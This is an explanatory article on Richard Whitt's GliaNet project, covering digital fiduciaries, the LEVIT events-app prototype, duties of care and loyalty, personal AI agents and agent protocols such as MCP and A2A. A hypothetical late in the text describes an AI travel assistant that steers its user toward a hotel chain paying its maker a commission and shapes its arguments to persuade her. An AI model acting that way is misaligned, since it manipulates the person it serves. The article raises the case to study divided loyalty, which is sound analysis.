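# Richard Whitt's Mozilla fellowship, the GliaNet project and trustworthy AI agents

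## Whitt's Mozilla fellowship and the LEVIT prototype

Richard Whitt is an American technology lawyer and former Google executive. He argues that firms, and more recently AI agents, should represent people in their dealings with large online platforms and owe them the kind of legal duty that a doctor owes a patient or a lawyer a client. He calls the project GliaNet (GLIAnet in early texts), from the Greek for glue, and envisions it as a layer of trustworthy intermediaries on top of the existing Web. He did much of the groundwork from 2018 to 2022 as a fellow of the Mozilla Foundation, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser. LEVIT, a small app for finding local events, dates from the same period and was meant to be the first demonstration that the idea could work as a product.

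Whitt's background is in telecommunications policy. *Richard Whitt*, a biography from the Colorado technology law centre Silicon Flatirons, says he worked at Washington law firms from 1988 and then at the telephone company MCI from 1994 to 2006, where he led policy teams. He was at Google from 2007 to 2018, including four years as corporate director for strategic initiatives, and towards the end he worked with Vint Cerf, one of the designers of the internet's basic protocols. After the Mozilla fellowship, he ran government relations and public policy from 2022 to 2024 at Twilio, whose software lets other companies send texts and place calls. Since then he has worked on GliaNet, as head of an alliance of technology companies named after it.

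In an early interview with Joe Weinman, a writer on cloud computing, Whitt said that the platform companies, one of which had employed him, were not malevolent and had built popular tools that people use by choice. He objected to their incentives. He thought a company that makes its money from personal data would find the pull to use more of it "pretty irresistible", whatever its staff intended, so he wanted a second ecosystem with a different source of income. He gave the example of television, where broadcasters sell advertising and Netflix charges viewers.

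### The fellowship, and when GliaNet began

A Mozilla fellowship pays people to work on their own projects. Mozilla's *Seeking Fellows for a Better Internet* (2018), the call for the cohort that Whitt joined, offered $1.2 million in support and a ten-month tenure. The foundation wanted activists to work inside civil society organisations, scientists to bring open-source habits into research, and technology policy specialists to work independently. Fellows could design products, run campaigns or try to influence policy. Whitt was almost certainly on the policy track, since Mozilla (2018) named no host organisation for him when it introduced its 25 new fellows, who started on 1 September.

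The project Mozilla announced for Whitt was "openness by design", not GLIAnet. He was to spend twelve months on research, writing and meetings about the role of openness in different technologies and how to press the industry for more of it.

By the following spring Whitt was presenting a different project, GLIAnet. *Hey Kids, Let’s Build a Trustworthy, Decentralized, User-Focused Web Ecosystem!* contains his notes from a session he led at the Internet Identity Workshop, a gathering of people who build login and identity systems. The notes describe GLIAnet as a project he ran "in his capacity as fellow at the Mozilla Foundation". The workshop programme lists the session on Wednesday 1 May 2019, eight months into the fellowship (IIW, 2019), and this is the earliest record of GLIAnet with a firm date.

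Sources disagree about when Whitt launched the initiative. Silicon Flatirons and Tech Policy Press' *Richard Whitt* both give 2018, while Mozilla's later profile of his company gives 2019. He may well have begun work in 2018, since the biographies presumably rest on his own account, but no document from that year confirms it. Silicon Flatirons adds that he launched GliaNet under his nonprofit, the GLIA Foundation, but Cause IQ's *Glia Foundation*, a listing compiled from American tax filings, gives 2020 as the year the foundation was formed. The foundation may have existed informally before then. The documents show that the project was public by 1 May 2019, and only the biographies support an earlier start.

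GLIAnet was already an elaborate project by then. Engineers often picture a network as a stack of seven layers, from the physical cable at the bottom to the application at the top. Whitt took a joke extension of that stack from the software engineer Evi Nemeth and used it seriously. Above the seven layers of code he put layers for money ("Players"), politics ("Rules") and everybody ("Humanity"), and argued that change needed concerted action at each. His seven proposals for the code layers included data "lifestreams", personal AI "avatars", identity "personas" that people would control themselves, and small local clouds in place of distant data centres. According to Whitt's notes, the participants broadly agreed with the diagnosis and the remedies and made useful comments on feasibility. This is weak evidence of how the plan was received, because he was both the host and the note-taker. The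 notes do show that GLIAnet included an AI system acting for one person from its first public presentation, more than three years before ChatGPT.

Meanwhile, Mozilla published a draft of its white paper *Creating Trustworthy AI* in May 2020 and the final version on 15 December (Mozilla, 2020). The paper defines trustworthy AI as "AI that is demonstrably worthy of trust", meaning "tech that considers accountability, agency, and individual and collective well-being". Mozilla took the term from the European Union's expert group on AI and applied it to consumer products such as social media, search engines, smart speakers and lending platforms. It also defined "AI" very broadly, to include everything from simple automation to complex machine learning, as well as the people who maintain the systems. This definition covers an events app with a matching algorithm.

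Whitt's project began before this paper, so it cannot have started as an application of it, but the earlier date does not show that the paper drew on his work. Mozilla traced the draft to 18 months of conversation and research, which began in late 2018, about when Whitt arrived. Its announcement named other fellows and awardees as working on related questions, but not Whitt. His project and the paper overlap most on agency. *Accelerating Progress Toward Trustworthy AI*, in which Surman, Bdeir and colleagues updated the paper, describes agency as users regaining control over what happens to them online, and accountability as companies answering for harm that their AI systems cause. Whitt shares the first aim. For accountability, he adds a professional whom the user engages and who answers to the user, which Mozilla's definition does not require.

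### What a fiduciary owes

The model for that professional is the fiduciary, a person or firm that holds power over someone's affairs and must by law use it for that person's benefit. A patient cannot check a diagnosis and most clients cannot judge a contract, which is why they go to an expert. The expert also learns things that would be worth money to other people, such as an illness, a debt or a plan to sell the house. Because the client has no good way to protect itself by checking or bargaining, a fiduciary may not look after its own interests the way an ordinary seller may within the limits of the contract and the general law.

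The two main fiduciary duties are care and loyalty. The duty of care requires the fiduciary to act prudently and avoid harming the client, so a trustee who puts a family's savings into a company without reading its accounts breaches it even if he means well. The thin form of the duty of loyalty forbids conflicts of interest, so a lawyer cannot act for both sides of a lawsuit. The thick form also requires the fiduciary to promote the client's best interests. In the Weinman interview, Whitt also listed good faith, candour and confidentiality.

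Confidentiality is the fiduciary duty that carries over most easily to the Web. LPE Project's *when all you have is a fiduciary*, an essay on platform regulation, notes that doctors and lawyers need information to do their jobs, as platforms do, and that fiduciary law makes sure they use it only for that purpose. The essay is more guarded about platforms' other activities, some of which it considers a poor fit for fiduciary principles. In the Weinman interview, Whitt avoids part of that difficulty by leaving the platforms as they are and putting a separate intermediary in front of them, much as a house buyer hires an inspector with no stake in the sale instead of expecting the seller to be loyal.

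The intermediary described in that interview, then called a "TrustMediary", would keep a client's passwords and subscriptions, set up a digital wallet, deal with terms of service, watch for harmful sites and moderate content feeds. A bank, a newspaper, a public library or a start-up could take on the role. LEVIT was a first attempt at one narrow part of this work.

### How LEVIT was supposed to work

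LEVIT, short for Local Events and Venues Interactive Tracker, was the first product of Deeper Edge, a California company that Whitt set up to give GLIAnet the commercial proof of concept it lacked. Nearly all the available information about LEVIT and Deeper Edge comes from a favorable profile by Mozilla, which was funding him. The profile is undated, but it refers back to 2019 and describes Whitt as a current fellow, so it was written between 2019 and 2022.

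The user starts by telling the app which musicians, sports teams, restaurants, actors, authors and social issues interest her. LEVIT keeps her answers on the client side of the app, and Deeper Edge "does not directly access, or seek to share" them. A conventional events site would store them on its own servers and use them to build a profile for its own marketing or someone else's. LEVIT then searches the Web "in anonymous mode" for concerts, restaurant openings, exhibitions, matches and related news, while resisting the usual tracking. It puts the results in one calendar, which the user can merge with her existing one.

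Mozilla does not explain how the anonymous search works, though the privacy of the whole design depends on it. The search could work in at least two ways. The app could download every listing for a city and do the matching on the user's device, which would reveal only that somebody wanted that city's listings. Or it could send out specific queries, for one band, one football club and one kind of restaurant, which would reveal a good deal to the sites receiving them, particularly if the queries arrived together from one network address. Mozilla writes that "only the bare minimum need be revealed", which suggests that some information does leave the device, but it does not say how much.

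A second gap, more interesting for Whitt's argument, is that Mozilla speaks of "fiduciary-based services" throughout but describes no contract, charter or terms of service that would have let a LEVIT user enforce a fiduciary duty against Deeper Edge in court. A duty of confidentiality adds little if the software keeps the data from Deeper Edge. But Mozilla describes LEVIT as a web app, and the maker of a web app can ordinarily change the code that runs in the user's browser from one visit to the next. The data therefore stays on the user's side only as long as the company keeps sending code that leaves it there, and hardly any user could tell if the company stopped. Fiduciary law exists for this kind of unequal position, and a binding duty would also cover the choice of events, where a firm could quietly favour venues that pay it.

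LEVIT had two proposed funding models. The main one was a modest monthly fee (Mozilla gives no figure), which fits the duty of loyalty well because only the client pays. The alternative was a version with advertising, restricted to contextual ads. These are chosen to match what is on the screen, such as an ad for a guitar shop beside a concert listing, and need no record of the person looking. On most websites, that clearly separates them from ads targeted at a person. The distinction is less clear in LEVIT, where the screen shows a calendar made from the user's own preferences, so an ad that matches the calendar also matches her. If the app selected ads on her device, the advertiser would still learn nothing until she clicked. But there would still be a conflict of interest, because the businesses most likely to advertise in an events calendar are the venues that the app is supposed to choose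 among on her behalf.

### What Deeper Edge built

LEVIT appears to have been less developed than Mozilla's description suggests. Mozilla calls it a "first prototype" and "the first-ever app" to combine an online fiduciary with a convenient software package, but later in the same profile places it in the "proof of concept" phase and says the company plans to move it "from R&D to prototype to a fully-functioning app" in the months ahead. Deeper Edge had probably done some early prototyping, enough to settle the calendar format and lean towards a subscription, while the client-side storage, the anonymous search and both payment schemes were still only planned. Mozilla reports no users, trial or published code.

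Searches for LEVIT and Deeper Edge turn up no sign that the app was ever released, and no account of either apart from Mozilla's. Whitt's later biographies omit Deeper Edge, although the one at Silicon Flatirons goes back to his law-firm work in 1988 and the one at Tech Policy Press to his arrival at Google in 2007. When Whitt visited the University of Technology Sydney in November 2023, Molitorisz (2023) reported his case for digital fiduciaries and personal AIs in some detail, but the examples did not include an events app. None of this proves that the company closed, since a small LLC can stay dormant for years. If the work stopped, Whitt's move to Twilio in 2022 would be an obvious reason, but that is a guess.

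So the prototype cannot show whether people would pay a monthly fee for an intermediary loyal to them, which was the commercial question Deeper Edge existed to answer. Whitt's fellowship did produce a much fuller written account of the idea. His 2021 law journal article, *Hacking the SEAMs*, made digital fiduciaries one part of a general plan to replace the Web's present business model.

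## The Net fiduciary proposal, from the law papers to Reweaving the Web

*Old School Goes Online*, which Whitt presented at a telecommunications policy conference in 2019 and published the following year in a Santa Clara University law journal, lays the legal groundwork for *Hacking the SEAMs*. Whitt started from a proposal by Jack Balkin, a constitutional lawyer at Yale, that the law should treat companies such as Facebook and Google as fiduciaries for their users' data. By the end of 2018, a group of senators had put a version of the idea into a bill. Whitt thought that a different kind of company should take on the role voluntarily.

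### Balkin's information fiduciaries

In *Information Fiduciaries in the Digital Age*, Balkin (2014) based his argument on professional secrecy. A lawyer who learns something damaging about a client may not sell it and cannot claim free speech as a defence, although a stranger who learned the same thing might have a constitutional right to repeat it. Companies in the United States can challenge a privacy law as a limit on speech, and Balkin hoped that a law based on relationships of trust would survive such a challenge. He also thought that the police might then need a warrant to get data from an information fiduciary.

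Without such a law, an online service owes its users little more than it promises in its terms of service, which it can usually rewrite. An information fiduciary could not use its users' data against them, even if it had never promised not to. Balkin wanted the duties to fit the service, so they would demand less loyalty than a doctor's and leave more room for trade secrets and self-interest than a psychotherapist gets. He based them on the trust and dependence a company creates, not on its size. Unver (2025) builds on this model in *From Information Fiduciaries to AI* to ask whether fiduciary duties remain relevant to AI systems.

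A firm can become a fiduciary by consenting to the duties, as Whitt notes in his paper, or the law can impose them because of the firm's position. Balkin relied mostly on position and Whitt on consent, but Balkin also discussed voluntary arrangements. His 2014 post passed on a suggestion from Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, that government could offer tax breaks or legal immunities to firms that designate themselves fiduciaries. In 2016 Balkin and Zittrain proposed a federal statute that would let companies choose to become fiduciaries, as the law professor David Pozen told the Los Angeles Review of Books.

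Balkin and Whitt differ more over who the fiduciary should be. Balkin assigns the role to the platform that already holds the data, while Whitt proposes a separate firm that a person hires to deal with the platforms. This firm accepts a stronger duty of loyalty than Balkin asked of Facebook. Whitt first called it a "digital trustmediary", then a digital fiduciary, and later a Net fiduciary. He considered the two models complementary and ended his paper with ways of combining them.

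### The SEAMs cycle and the limits of regulation

By 2021 Whitt was using the name SEAMs, for "surveil, extract, analyse, manipulate", for what he wanted to replace. Phones, websites and doorbell cameras monitor a person, the platform collects the data, and its algorithms draw inferences from it. The platform then uses these to change what the person does and tracks the result, so that the next round starts with better data.

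Whitt emphasizes manipulation, the last of the four steps, most. He argues that companies would not pay for the first three if it did not work extremely well. He takes three techniques from Shoshana Zuboff, whose research included interviews with engineers and managers at the platforms: subtle cues in the way a page presents choices ("tuning"), control over a person's immediate surroundings ("herding") and rewards for the desired behaviour ("conditioning"). A company that knows enough about a buyer can also charge her the most she is willing to pay.

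Whitt's argument from spending is weaker than he suggests. Advertisers also pay to reach people who already want the product, and they would pay for manipulation that didn't work if they believed it did. His definition of manipulation is also very broad. He accepts that some readers will find the word harsh, but defends it with a dictionary sense that includes skilful influence, which would cover a librarian's good recommendation. This is a problem for his own proposal, because his intermediaries would also filter and recommend. They can be distinguished from the platforms only by whose interests their influence serves.

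Whitt supports most of the usual remedies, including stronger government oversight, transparency rules, the right to move data between platforms, and the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. He calls them "necessary, yet insufficient" because they leave the platforms in control of their systems. Large companies can also absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small rivals, and rules about conduct are hard to write and enforce. For example, people can click away a cookie notice without reading it. He also thinks privacy law falls short because it mostly protects data about individuals, while platforms can also influence people with data about groups.

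Some of this is an argument for different regulation. A government worried about the platforms' power could break them up, for instance, without creating new intermediaries. Whitt's narrower and better point is that even a perfectly enforced ban on harm gives nobody a reason to work for the user. A law that stops a platform from selling her data doesn't provide anyone to read contracts for her or look for a better deal.

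### Three levels of duty

In the PEP model (Protect, Enhance, Promote), Whitt matches more ambitious services with stronger duties. At the Protect level, a firm is a "data guardian" that updates software, manages passwords, adjusts privacy settings and helps with terms of service. It owes the client both the ordinary legal duty to do no harm and the fiduciary's duty to act prudently, which are two forms of the duty of care. At the Enhance level, it becomes an "information mediator" that filters all of the client's online life, flags bots, warns of deepfakes and presents the client's own terms to websites. It also takes on the thin duty of loyalty, which forbids conflicts of interest. At the Promote level, it becomes a "digital advocate" and adds the thick duty of loyalty, which requires it to advance the client's best interests. It does this with tools such as personal data stores and, eventually,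 a personal AI agent.

In *Rise of the Knowmebots*, Whitt (2025) says that a guardian should be open about its data policies, take prudent steps against hackers and refuse to sell or share data with untrusted third parties. So at Protect, a firm that filters a woman's news feed must keep her reading history safe, since it might reveal an illness or her politics. But a duty of care does not forbid conflicts of interest. The firm could take money from a newspaper to move its articles up her feed as long as this did her no harm, and readers seldom suffer provable harm from seeing one decent newspaper more often than another.

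Enhance rules out that payment. Whitt wants the mediator to stand between the customer and her sources of news "in an unbiased manner". Any filter has to put some story first, so the workable test is whether the firm has a stake in the order. The firm could not take a share of advertising revenue from the sites it links to, and a filter owned by a media group would struggle to qualify. The mediator need not show initiative, though. If the woman asks for football and celebrity news, it can deliver that honestly and offer nothing more.

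An advocate has to do more. If the council planned to close her daughter's school, it would put the story at the top, even though she had never searched for it. It might also replace the platform's ranking algorithm with one that she controls. GliaNet's pledge for its firms gives such "algorithmic middleware" as an example of advancing a client's interests.

Now suppose she likes to read angry political posts late at night and sleeps badly afterwards. The advocate could show her the posts because she chose them, or hide them because they are bad for her. In *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2022), Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog ask whether loyalty should mean obedience or a pledge to decide in people's best interests. Whitt's emphasis on autonomy suggests obedience, but he also uses the phrase "best interests". An advocate that hid the posts without telling her would come close to what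 he calls manipulation. It could avoid the problem in this case by asking her first, but an agent that asks about everything saves her little effort.

The levels also correspond more closely to how sophisticated a service is than to how much damage a disloyal firm could do. Whitt puts password management at the Protect level, where the firm promises not to track the client but owes her no loyalty. A firm that holds all her passwords could hurt her far more than a biased news filter could.

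### Care by law, loyalty by choice

By 2025 Whitt had combined the PEP model with a proposal for legislation. The law would impose a general duty of care on every organisation that has access to personal data and uses it, while duties of loyalty would bind only the firms that chose to accept them. Whitt ends the paper with a draft code under which companies and governments whose systems make important decisions about people would owe them care, good faith and confidentiality, but not loyalty. His GLIA Foundation had sent a similar proposal to the European Commission in June 2020.

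In the news example, the social network, the broadband company and the filter would all owe the woman care by law. Only the filter would owe her loyalty, and only if it had promised to. The choice is about whether to enter the relationship. A lawyer may turn down a client but may not betray one she has accepted, and Whitt wants firms to bind themselves in the same way, by law or by contract. Richards and Hartzog would go further and write loyalty into privacy law for companies that people trust with their data. (At one point in the 2025 paper Whitt calls his intermediaries "entrustors". This is a slip, since in fiduciary law the entrustor is the client, as he explains correctly two pages earlier.)

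Loyalty has limits in this scheme, and a firm that stays at Protect owes none. Whitt also lists compliance with legal requirements among the signs that an agent properly represents someone, which presumably means that a loyal firm could not help a client hide income from the tax office. Fiduciary law ordinarily also allows conflicts of interest that the client understands and accepts, as when two business partners let one lawyer draft their agreement, and Whitt's list includes informed consent. But applying this exception loosely would undo much of the scheme, because platforms already obtain their users' "consent" to nearly everything.

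### How the objections to Balkin apply to Whitt

The best-known attack on information fiduciaries is *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), by Pozen and Lina Khan, who later chaired the US Federal Trade Commission. They agreed that the harms of dominant platforms call for legal intervention but doubted that fiduciary duties were the right kind. They were writing about Facebook, and their critique applies rather differently to a voluntary intermediary.

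Facebook's directors already owe duties to its shareholders. In *Symposium*, a short summary of their case, Khan and Pozen warned that what is good for users will often be bad for shareholders, so a second set of duties would divide the company's loyalties. Andrew Tuch, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, thought they had confused two fiduciaries. *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (Tuch, 2021) pointed out that the company would owe duties to its users, while its directors would still owe theirs to shareholders. Goldman Sachs and BlackRock already have this arrangement when they act for clients. Both are incorporated in Delaware, whose corporate law was at issue and does not let directors break the law for profit.

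Tuch has the stronger legal argument, and it helps Whitt, since a Net fiduciary with shareholders would be in the same position. But Tuch's reply works only if the law imposes the duty to clients. If a firm's loyalty is only a term in its contracts, the directors can drop it for new customers when it becomes expensive, or decide that breaking it and paying damages is cheaper. Whitt's 2021 article proposes a partial remedy, the "D-corp", a new type of for-profit company whose charter would contain the duties of care and loyalty.

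Whitt's proposal gains most on advertising. Khan and Pozen argued that Facebook would have little reason to put users first while advertisers were its only paying customers, and they noted that Balkin had ruled out dismantling that business. Tuch answered that self-interest is often the reason for imposing fiduciary duties. He added that if strong duties forced companies to change how they make money, Khan and Pozen might have reason to welcome those duties. A firm funded only by subscriptions avoids this dispute. But Whitt's list of possible income also includes fees per transaction and arrangements with commercial brands, and a firm that earns money whenever its client buys has a reason to encourage more purchases.

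His version also looks more like a profession. Khan and Pozen observed that Facebook provides access to a communications network, which doesn't require tracking people across the internet, and offers no expert judgement comparable to a doctor's. They cited surveys suggesting that more than two thirds of its users did not know it collected data to classify their interests, so it is hard to argue that they had agreed to the relationship. By contrast, someone who hires a news filter knows she has hired it, wants its judgement, and has to reveal her interests for it to work.

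The objection about market power still stands. Khan and Pozen attributed many of the harms to Facebook's dominance combined with its business model, and feared that a fiduciary law would make people complacent about both. Tuch wanted to rebut two bad objections, not to show that the model would solve the worst problems, and he left open how it compares with alternatives. Whitt's firms would not directly reduce dominance either. A news filter needs the platform to provide the feed, and Whitt conceded in 2021 that platforms might refuse to deal with intermediaries, in which case lawmakers might have to step in. A voluntary scheme could even make people more complacent than a compulsory one would, because a platform under pressure could point to it as the market's own solution.

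### Why would anyone sign up?

A statute that imposed Balkin's duties on Facebook would cover all its American users as soon as it took effect, while a voluntary duty of loyalty protects only the clients of firms that accept it. It is not obvious why many firms would. A firm that did would give up income from advertising and data, take on legal liability, and compete with free services.

Clients also cannot easily tell a loyal firm from one that only advertises loyalty, because they cannot check the work themselves. If false promises go unpunished, honest firms will struggle to charge more for keeping theirs. Enforcement therefore matters commercially as well as legally. In March 2025, the GliaNet Alliance was still considering what recourse clients should have after a breach, according to the Trust over IP Foundation's *EGWG 2025-03-20* (2025). Google's NotebookLM generated this summary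 of a talk by Whitt, and he checked it.

The comparison with doctors and lawyers leaves out part of the difficulty. Lawyers need a state licence that requires loyalty to their clients, so they do not compete with free lawyers paid by the other side. Net fiduciaries would have to win customers from companies that owe those customers a duty of care at most.

Whitt answers with the theory of change in his book *Reweaving the Web* (2024). As he restates it in the 2025 paper, relationships based on trust and protection will bring in at least as much money as the SEAMs cycle does. His 2021 article describes the likely mechanism, in which a client who trusts a firm tells it more, the firm can then do more for her, and her trust grows. This is plausible up to a point, since people tell their accountants things they would not tell a shop. The same loop would also make it harder for the client to leave.

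The claim is very ambitious as a revenue forecast, though, because the SEAMs companies include some of the most profitable in history. A Net fiduciary could survive on much less. Password managers already sell subscriptions, and a few million paying clients might support a respectable industry. But an industry that size would not replace the Web's business model, which is what Whitt set out to do. He accepts that the proof has to come from building a Net fiduciary, and LEVIT, which might have supplied some evidence, apparently never reached customers.

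Government could improve the odds. Whitt mentions a proposal by the legal scholar Chinmayi Sharma to license AI engineers and protect those who meet a professional standard from malpractice claims. He considers such protection an attractive incentive, and it resembles the immunities Zittrain had in mind. But protecting the firm takes away some of the client's power to sue, which is much of what makes the promise worth paying for. Whitt suggested in 2021 that targeted subsidies might be necessary for people who could not afford a subscription.

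The book's other additions are harder to separate from the papers. The 2021 article already had an action plan in an appendix, and it took its strategy from the systems theorist Donella Meadows, who advised reformers to keep pointing out the failures of an old paradigm while building a new one. According to Tech Policy Press, the book presents a theory of change and action plans for all of GliaNet. The Rockefeller Foundation's page about the book, *Reweaving the Web*, describes its central proposal as a new profession of Net fiduciaries, which was one option among several in 2021.

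Searches found no independent review of the book, and no outside economist or lawyer appears to have examined its business case in print. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society lists a radio interview in which Whitt discusses the book with the host Dave Levine, and the Trust over IP summary mentions endorsements from prominent people in technology and policy.

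## The personal AI agent that answers to its user

The most ambitious service in Whitt's plan is a personal AI agent, which a Net fiduciary would offer at the top level of the PEP model. Whitt traces the idea to 1988, when Bob Kahn and Vint Cerf, later Whitt's colleague at Google, described "Knowbots", programs that would move between databases to answer a user's query. The title of Whitt's 2025 paper, *Rise of the Knowmebots*, is a pun on that name, since his agent would also need information about its user.

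Whitt proposed his own version, a "Personal AI", in 2021, during his fellowship. It would run on the user's device and keep her data there, and a digital fiduciary would manage it. It would make payments, set her preferences for news feeds and shops, negotiate with smart speakers and cameras over what they may record, and challenge a bank's or hospital's algorithm on her behalf. Running the agent locally doesn't determine whom it serves, because somebody still writes the software and sends the updates, as with LEVIT.

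### Capability and authority

Whitt treats what an agent can do and whom it acts for as separate dimensions. For the first he borrows the word "agenticity" from an OpenAI white paper of December 2023, which defined it as the degree to which a system can "adaptably achieve complex goals in complex environments with limited direct supervision". Its four components are the complexity of the goal, the complexity of the environment, the ability to cope with surprises, and independence from human help. A program that lists flights scores low on all four. One that can plan a week by the sea for under €2,000, and rebook the connection when the airline cancels it, scores high, even if it works for the airline.

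Whitt's own term, "agentiality", covers the second dimension, the degree to which an AI system has legal, formal or ethical authority to represent a person. He lists eleven signs of it. Several concern the user's agreement:

- a formal relationship, such as principal and agent
- explicit authorisation, such as informed consent
- an exchange of benefits, as in a contract
- an affirmative act, such as a signature
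- clear communication of instructions and trade-offs
- pauses or other deliberate friction that give her room to decide

The others are independence from the platform, an objective basis for trusting the provider, actual benefit to the user, and compliance with the terms of service and the law.

Whitt says no single sign is decisive, but he does not rank them. An ordinary chatbot company could claim about half, because its users clicked "I agree" and get something useful, and the company follows the law and its own terms. It is odd that the list includes the terms of service, since Whitt complains in the same paper that they are one-sided. The list also does not separate permission from loyalty, although a client can authorise an agent with full information and still be cheated by it.

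Whitt combines the dimensions by arguing that an agent's freedom to act should grow with its authority. A click on a consent box might be enough for it to suggest hotels, but it might need a signed mandate with a spending limit to pay for one. If nobody has confirmed the authority, Whitt considers the agent's actions "unwarranted", if not unethical. The rule gives a good reason to withhold powers from a very capable assistant whose maker has unclear loyalties. But he offers no way to measure agentiality, so nobody can use the rule to decide how much of it an agent needs before spending €2,000.

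### Why the agent must reach other platforms

Whitt wrote that a personal AI could operate only on the platform of the company that sponsored it. Such an agent represents its user poorly because it cannot compare the platform's offers with anyone else's, and it has little basis for disputing the platform's decisions if all its information comes from the platform. His remedy is vertical AI interoperability, the ability of a person's own agent to connect to and deal with the AI systems of large platforms. Horizontal interoperability connects equals, as when Gmail and Outlook exchange mail. He doubts that ordinary programming interfaces are enough, because the platform sets their terms and designs them to give developers access to its resources, without providing for a client's intentions.

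Whitt's technical framework uses the Levels of Conceptual Interoperability Model, which Andreas Tolk and colleagues developed from 2003. Whitt adds two layers to the model's six. He describes the layers abstractly, so the right-hand column applies them to a hotel booking.

| Layer | What the two systems need | In a hotel booking |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | A connection that carries data | The agent reaches the hotel's server |
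| Syntactical | A common data format | Dates and prices arrive in fields the agent can read |
| Semantic | Common meanings | "Free cancellation" means the same to both |
| Pragmatic | Knowledge of each other's procedures | The agent knows how long the hotel will hold a room |
| Dynamic | Awareness of how the exchange changes each side | Both register that the last room has gone |
| Conceptual | Compatible goals and assumptions | Both take the aim to be a quiet room under €150 |
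| Experiential (added) | Feedback from users | A guest reports that the quiet room faces a nightclub |
| Governance (added) | Legal, social and economic rules | A contract settles who may take commission |

The conceptual layer fits awkwardly here because engineers usually connect systems whose owners want the same result. A hotel wants a high price and its guest wants a low one, so their agents can understand each other's goals without sharing them.

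Whitt's design principle for these connections is "edge-to-all". The internet's end-to-end principle puts intelligence at the ends of the network and keeps the middle simple. Whitt observes that the big platforms took over one of those ends and tilted the relationship in their own favor, so he would shift control to the user's end. Under "edge-pull", the user's agent draws on a platform's resources and chooses what information reaches her. Under "edge-push", it sends her intentions into the platform's decision systems, or replaces those systems with her own. For a travel site, pull might mean handing over the full list of rooms and prices, and push might mean ranking them by distance from the beach, regardless of who paid for the top spot. The site has some reason to allow pull, since it sells rooms, but push would cost it advertising revenue.

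### The agent protocols of 2026

In the 2025 paper, Whitt wrote that no open standards or protocols yet supported vertical AI interoperability. This was already going out of date, because Anthropic had released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024, three months before the paper's date. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (2026) describes MCP as the predominant agent protocol. A company that uses MCP runs a server listing the tools it offers, such as a room search, and a compatible agent can find and call them. *InterSAGE* (2026) cites surveys that put downloads of MCP's developer kits above 97 million a month in early 2026.

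Google followed in April 2025 with Agent2Agent (A2A). An agent using A2A publishes a card describing its skills so that other agents can give it tasks. According to A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026), the standard joined the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, on 27 August. The foundation had 305 member organisations by late October, less than a year after its launch (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026).

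The term "vertical" can mislead because Whitt uses it differently from *LAP* (2026), a proposal for connecting agents to laboratory instruments. *LAP* calls MCP "vertical" because it links an agent to a tool, and A2A "horizontal" because it links agents to each other. Whitt uses "vertical" to describe a person's agent dealing with a much larger AI system. Either protocol could carry that exchange, since a hotel chain could offer its booking tool through MCP or its own sales agent through A2A.

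The connection Whitt found missing now exists, and so does much of edge-pull. The upper layers of his framework are less complete. *InterSAGE* notes that existing protocols mostly cover how agents find each other, exchange messages and call tools. An open protocol also can't force a platform to admit an outside agent.

The governance layer is the weakest. Kang and Diponegoro (2026), in *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, checked five protocols for six functions, including voting, escalation to a human and a reliable record of decisions. No protocol scored more than two points out of twelve. Kang works for a cloud consultancy, and the pair had in mind groups of agents making joint decisions inside companies. A holiday agent doesn't need to vote, but it does need a tamper-proof record, because a client who suspects a kickback would otherwise struggle to show which hotels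 the agent had compared. MCP only partly provides for such a record, and A2A does not.

That gap may be temporary. A2A already allowed extensions, though Kang and Diponegoro found that nobody had proposed one for governance. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* describes an extensions framework in MCP's July version. The US standards agency NIST has also started an initiative on AI agents, which has supported a concept paper on their identity and authorisation. That work comes closer to agentiality, but showing that a user authorised an agent doesn't prove that the agent is loyal to her.

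### A holiday with a commission

Suppose a woman asks her assistant to book a week in Lisbon, and the assistant's maker earns a commission from one hotel chain. Whitt quotes a similar case from Bruce Schneier, a security technologist. (His footnote cites the wrong essay. The passage appears in *The Need for Trustworthy AI*, on Schneier's site, and Fortune (2023) published it that July.)

Capability lets the assistant work out that she needs a lift because of her bad knee, pay for the room and rebook if the hotel closes. It also makes the commission more dangerous, because an assistant with detailed information about her can work out which arguments will persuade her. Her authorisation gives the assistant a card and a spending limit, and its terms should settle whether the maker may take the chain's commission. As with the news filter, a duty of care alone would allow the commission, but a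 duty of loyalty would require her informed consent. The thick form of loyalty would also require a proper search for the best room. Interoperability lets the assistant get live prices from rival chains and small guesthouses, and lets her use a second agent to check its work.

Even with all three in place, disloyalty would be hard to prove. Say the chain's hotel costs €8 a night more than its nearest rival and is 200 metres closer to the river. Both a loyal agent and a bribed one might recommend it. The bias would show up only across thousands of bookings, which the maker can see but the client can't.

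An independent agent might also inherit somebody else's bias. Whitt points out that AI start-ups depend on the big technology companies for computing power and other resources, so a firm loyal to its clients may have to rent a model from a company that isn't. He hopes that small language models, built to represent one person or a small community, will give users more control. But he expects them to work alongside the large ones, so some of the dependence would remain.

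### DeepMind's four parties and Whitt's one

The commission puts the user's interests in conflict with the developer's. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, a 2024 paper by Iason Gabriel, Arianna Manzini, Geoff Keeling and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere, adds two more parties, the assistant itself and society. In Whitt's summary of the paper, an assistant should benefit its user when and how she expects, but this is not enough, because alignment has to balance the interests of all four. These can conflict even without a kickback, since users might want privacy protections so strong that the developer could no longer pay for the service.

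Whitt welcomes Google's candour about these conflicts but objects that the arrangement has "no clear primary". He puts the user at the centre of a set of rings, surrounded by her trusted intermediary, the developer, the agent and society. DeepMind's researchers also suggested that developers might owe users a duty of care, but doubted that the professional duties of doctors and therapists would carry over directly. Whitt replies, "well, why not?" One possible reason is that a therapist can adjust to each patient, while a developer sets policies for millions of people.

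The two accounts would probably agree about the hotel commission, since the developer gains at the user's expense. They differ when the user gains at the expense of others. Her agent might reserve refundable rooms in ten hotels and cancel nine the night before, which is convenient for her but bad for the hotels and other travellers. A four-party account would include those losses from the start. Whitt begins with her interests and then allows exceptions, like a doctor's duty to report a contagious patient, and he leaves the balancing test for later work. His account is clearer about commissions but less helpful on the ten rooms, and that kind of problem will grow if millions of people have such agents.

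### Experiments on divided loyalty

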